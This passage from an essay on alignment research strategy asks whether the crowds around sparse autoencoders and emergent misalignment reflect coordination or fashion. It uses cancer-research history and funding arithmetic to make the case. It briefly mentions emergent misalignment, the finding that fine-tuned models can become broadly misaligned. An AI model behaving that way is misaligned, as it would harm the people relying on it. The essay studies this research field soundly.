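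Researchers' response to negative results is a good test of whether they are coordinating or following a fashion only if one looks at which projects they drop. Fashions also end, often suddenly, so a fall in the number of people using a method proves little. Staying can be reasonable if the bad result concerns only one use of the method. The clearest warning of fashion is a long delay before people respond to bad results. In 1974 a committee wrote an extremely critical review of a large US programme based on the idea that viruses cause many human cancers, but the National Cancer Institute did not break the programme up until 1980.

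A rival approach doesn't need as many researchers as the leading one, but it needs enough to produce a result that would change minds. As oncogene research grew, the National Cancer Institute cut funding for chemotherapy research by about 30 percent in six years. The director defended the cut on scientific grounds, and the field could still produce results with the money it had left. If only two people with no laboratory had remained, a lack of good results would not have been evidence against chemotherapy.

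### What the questions would have shown

The table below applies the questions to sparse autoencoders at the end of March 2024 and the end of April 2025, and to emergent misalignment at the end of November 2025. Each entry uses only what people could have known by that date.

| Question | SAEs, March 2024 | SAEs, April 2025 | Emergent misalignment, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reasoning | Coordination among the founders; evidence missing for those who followed | Evidence missing | Evidence missing, but newcomers could cheaply check for themselves |
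| Others make the work worth more | Leans towards coordination; some shared code, few large shared resources | Coordination | Coordination |
| Early replication and simple baselines | Mixed; good replication, no strong test on a practical task | Leans towards fashion; the important comparisons came late and went badly | Mixed; quick replication, weak measurement |
| Sceptics use the tools | Evidence missing | Coordination | Leans towards coordination; other agendas used them, evidence missing on sceptics |
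| Effort falls after negative results | Too early to test | Leans towards coordination; one leading team cut back, too early for the rest | Too early to test |
| Latest entrant adds much | Coordination | Fashion for new designs, coordination for tests and new uses | Fashion for further demonstrations, coordination for explanations and prevention |
| A rival still has staff | Leans towards fashion; no headcount | Mixed | Coordination |
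| Overall | A reasonable bet with too few checks | Useful tools, too many people improving them | Coordination, with some duplication |

In March 2024, the best argument for joining the researchers working on SAEs was that two teams had independently obtained similar results from different models. Anthropic's researchers had also tried an early version of the random-network test in their 2023 paper. They trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many features that responded to a single word, but could make little sense of most of the others. They concluded that the trained model had learned a richer structure. A sceptic could still fairly have asked for the same test on larger models.

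Nobody had yet established whether SAEs would work on the largest models, so another capable team with enough computing power could add a great deal. The field lacked a test of SAEs against ordinary methods on a job that a safety team might need to do. Few people, if any, seemed to be carefully re-examining neurons, though nobody had counted. A funder who asked these questions would have had as good a reason to pay a few people to test SAEs as to support work on them.

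Nobody surveyed the newcomers, so it is hard to know how independently they chose. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a later retrospective by the interpretability researcher agarriga, gives much of the credit for the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the number of excited young people Nanda was mentoring. If so, interviews in 2024 would have found that many newcomers got their reasons from the same person, though those reasons could still have been right. But this is one researcher's recollection, from after opinion had changed, so it doesn't count towards either verdict in the table.

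By April 2025 the shared tools were much better, and people who doubted the method were using them to test it. The teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment had also used SAEs, which they could do without believing that the features were the model's true concepts.

The same evidence counted against adding more people to the usual work, since the next new design would probably add little given SAEBench's results. The comparison with linear probes had come about 17 months after Anthropic's first paper. Google DeepMind's team acted on that result at once without dropping SAEs entirely, as researchers following the evidence should. A month later, it was too early to say whether others would do the same.

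Researchers were already working on some alternatives to SAEs by then. Probes were in use, and agarriga describes how Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. Few people were studying neurons. In April 2025, a funder would have done best to stop paying for new SAE designs, keep the public tools running, and move some of the money to research on neurons and weights.

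Emergent misalignment differed mainly because its founding claim was easy to check. A team with modest resources could fine-tune an open model to see whether the effect appeared. Many newcomers were probably responding to a single paper from early 2025, but copying is less dangerous when people test a claim as they join. Several teams had reproduced the effect within months, and their models and data made later projects easier. The topic was also too small to crowd out other topics, accounting for only about 2 percent of the outputs in the *Shallow review*.

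Crude measurement and repeated demonstrations were visible weaknesses by November 2025. One more team would have been most useful building a proper benchmark or testing the competing explanations. Nobody could yet say how people would respond to a serious negative result, because there had hardly been any.

### How far can the answers be trusted?

Nobody has validated these questions. Researchers could test them by picking perhaps forty crowded topics from the past, giving assessors only the papers available at an early date, and checking whether the assessors' verdicts predicted which topics other scientists later found useful. The assessors would have to be unfamiliar with the topics so that they didn't already know how each one turned out.

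Without such a study, even a fairly good test can mislead. Suppose that 30 of 100 crowded agendas are fashions, and that a test correctly flags 70 percent of the fashions but also flags 30 percent of the others. It would flag 21 of each, so a flagged agenda would be as likely to be coordination as fashion. If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 70 percent of the agendas flagged by both would be fashions. But the mistakes probably aren't independent. For example, an agenda may have no replications and no outside users simply because it is very new. If an agenda fails several tests because of its age, those failures should together count as little more than one.

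A test can also give a false pass. In March 2024, Marks and colleagues' comparison with neurons would have satisfied anyone asking whether the field had tested SAEs against a simple baseline. Nobody reported until November 2025 that the comparison had been unfair to neurons. The test should therefore require that someone who wants the baseline to win has had a chance to set it up.

If funders announce the questions in advance, applicants will learn which answers funders want. Any applicant can write a paragraph about how the community makes their project more valuable. Other teams' use of their data, or an independent comparison with a simple method, is much harder to fake. Where possible, funders should therefore look at what people have done as well as what they say.

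Mixed cases are also common, as both SAE columns and the emergent misalignment column suggest. The virus programme that the National Cancer Institute broke up had cost almost $1 billion, and critics said it had done little to explain human cancer. But tumour virologists were among those who later found oncogenes in normal cells, and the director later said that this knowledge justified the entire cost. He had an obvious interest in defending the spending, but he could be right about the knowledge even if the critics were right that the programme was too large. The practical answer is to judge the parts of a mixed case separately. A funder can keep paying for a shared library of models and stop paying for the twentieth small variation on the method that produced them.

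Czarniawska and Panozzo would rather not discourage fashion at all. They regard it as a kind of experimental field, where people try out new practices before some of them become permanent. They also doubt that criticism can do much. They call Pitirim Sorokin's fierce 1956 attack on the fads of sociology extremely competent, but say that it "changed nothing". In their view, exposing an absurd fashion may send imitators in another direction, but it will not stop them imitating. Something like this may have happened with SAEs. agarriga reports hearing from people that SAEs don't work, implying that it would be better to work on something else, and considers this an overcorrection.

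This is a good argument against trying to abolish fashion, but a weaker one against trying to detect it. A funder can pay two people to work on a neglected baseline without changing how researchers imitate each other. If imitation is permanent, it is more important to have someone working outside the crowd.

The questions also don't test whether the crowd's goal is the right one. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* criticizes Fujimura's later book on cancer genetics for lacking a moral perspective on how some kinds of cancer research become priorities, which it considers a pressing moral issue. The same criticism would apply here, because a group of alignment researchers could share tools, replicate each other's work and respond promptly to evidence while solving a problem that matters little for safety. The group would pass most of the tests, but Wentworth and Dai would still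 want it to work on something else.

Finally, the outcome of an agenda doesn't show whether researchers had good reason to join it. Drugs that block the products of oncogenes now treat several cancers, and US regulators approved one of them, trastuzumab, for some breast cancers in 1998. That success doesn't show that the immunology student had a good reason to switch in the early 1980s, because the student followed the money and would have done so just as readily if the theory had been false. Similarly, disappointing results in 2025 don't show that it was foolish to work on SAEs in 2023, because an agenda with only a 40 percent chance of success can still be the best available choice.

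A funder that wants to learn from past decisions should write down, when making a grant, its estimate of how likely the work is to succeed and what result would change that estimate. A single outcome can't show whether its estimates are accurate, but over a few dozen grants it can check whether the projects it thought 40 percent likely to succeed did so about 40 percent of the time.

### Which questions should come first?

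A funder with only a few weeks should start by finding out whether anyone has compared the agenda's main method with the simplest alternative on a useful task. If nobody has, the funder can pay for the comparison. Suppose the funder is about to spend $1 million on new SAE designs, and a fair comparison costs $30,000. If the comparison has a 20 percent chance of showing that half the money would be wasted, it saves an expected $100,000. It would be worth running even at a 7 percent chance. The result would also be public, so it would help others deciding whether to join the agenda.

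Next, the funder should read the agenda's last ten outputs and ask what the field would have lost without each one. This takes a few days and is directly relevant to the decision, because a new grant pays for the next project, not the average of earlier ones. The funder should also put the question to at least one reader from outside the agenda, since people inside it may overrate small differences between methods.

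The third check is whether the best rival agenda has enough people to produce a convincing result, which a funder can usually learn from a few phone calls. A working team on the rival will probably expose a mistake about the main agenda. If nobody is working on the rival, funding a team is a cheap way to guard against that mistake, even for a funder that goes on to support the main agenda.

Questions about why people joined can wait, because answering them requires interviews, people often don't know their own motives, and a crowd that formed for poor reasons may still be doing work that deserves support. Reactions to negative results are more revealing, but a funder may have to wait years for one. In March 2024, the three quick checks would have shown that SAEs lacked a practical comparison, that another capable team could still contribute a lot, and that hardly anyone was known to be working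 on neurons. A funder could have acted on all three by supporting the SAE team and hiring two or three people to try to prove it wrong.
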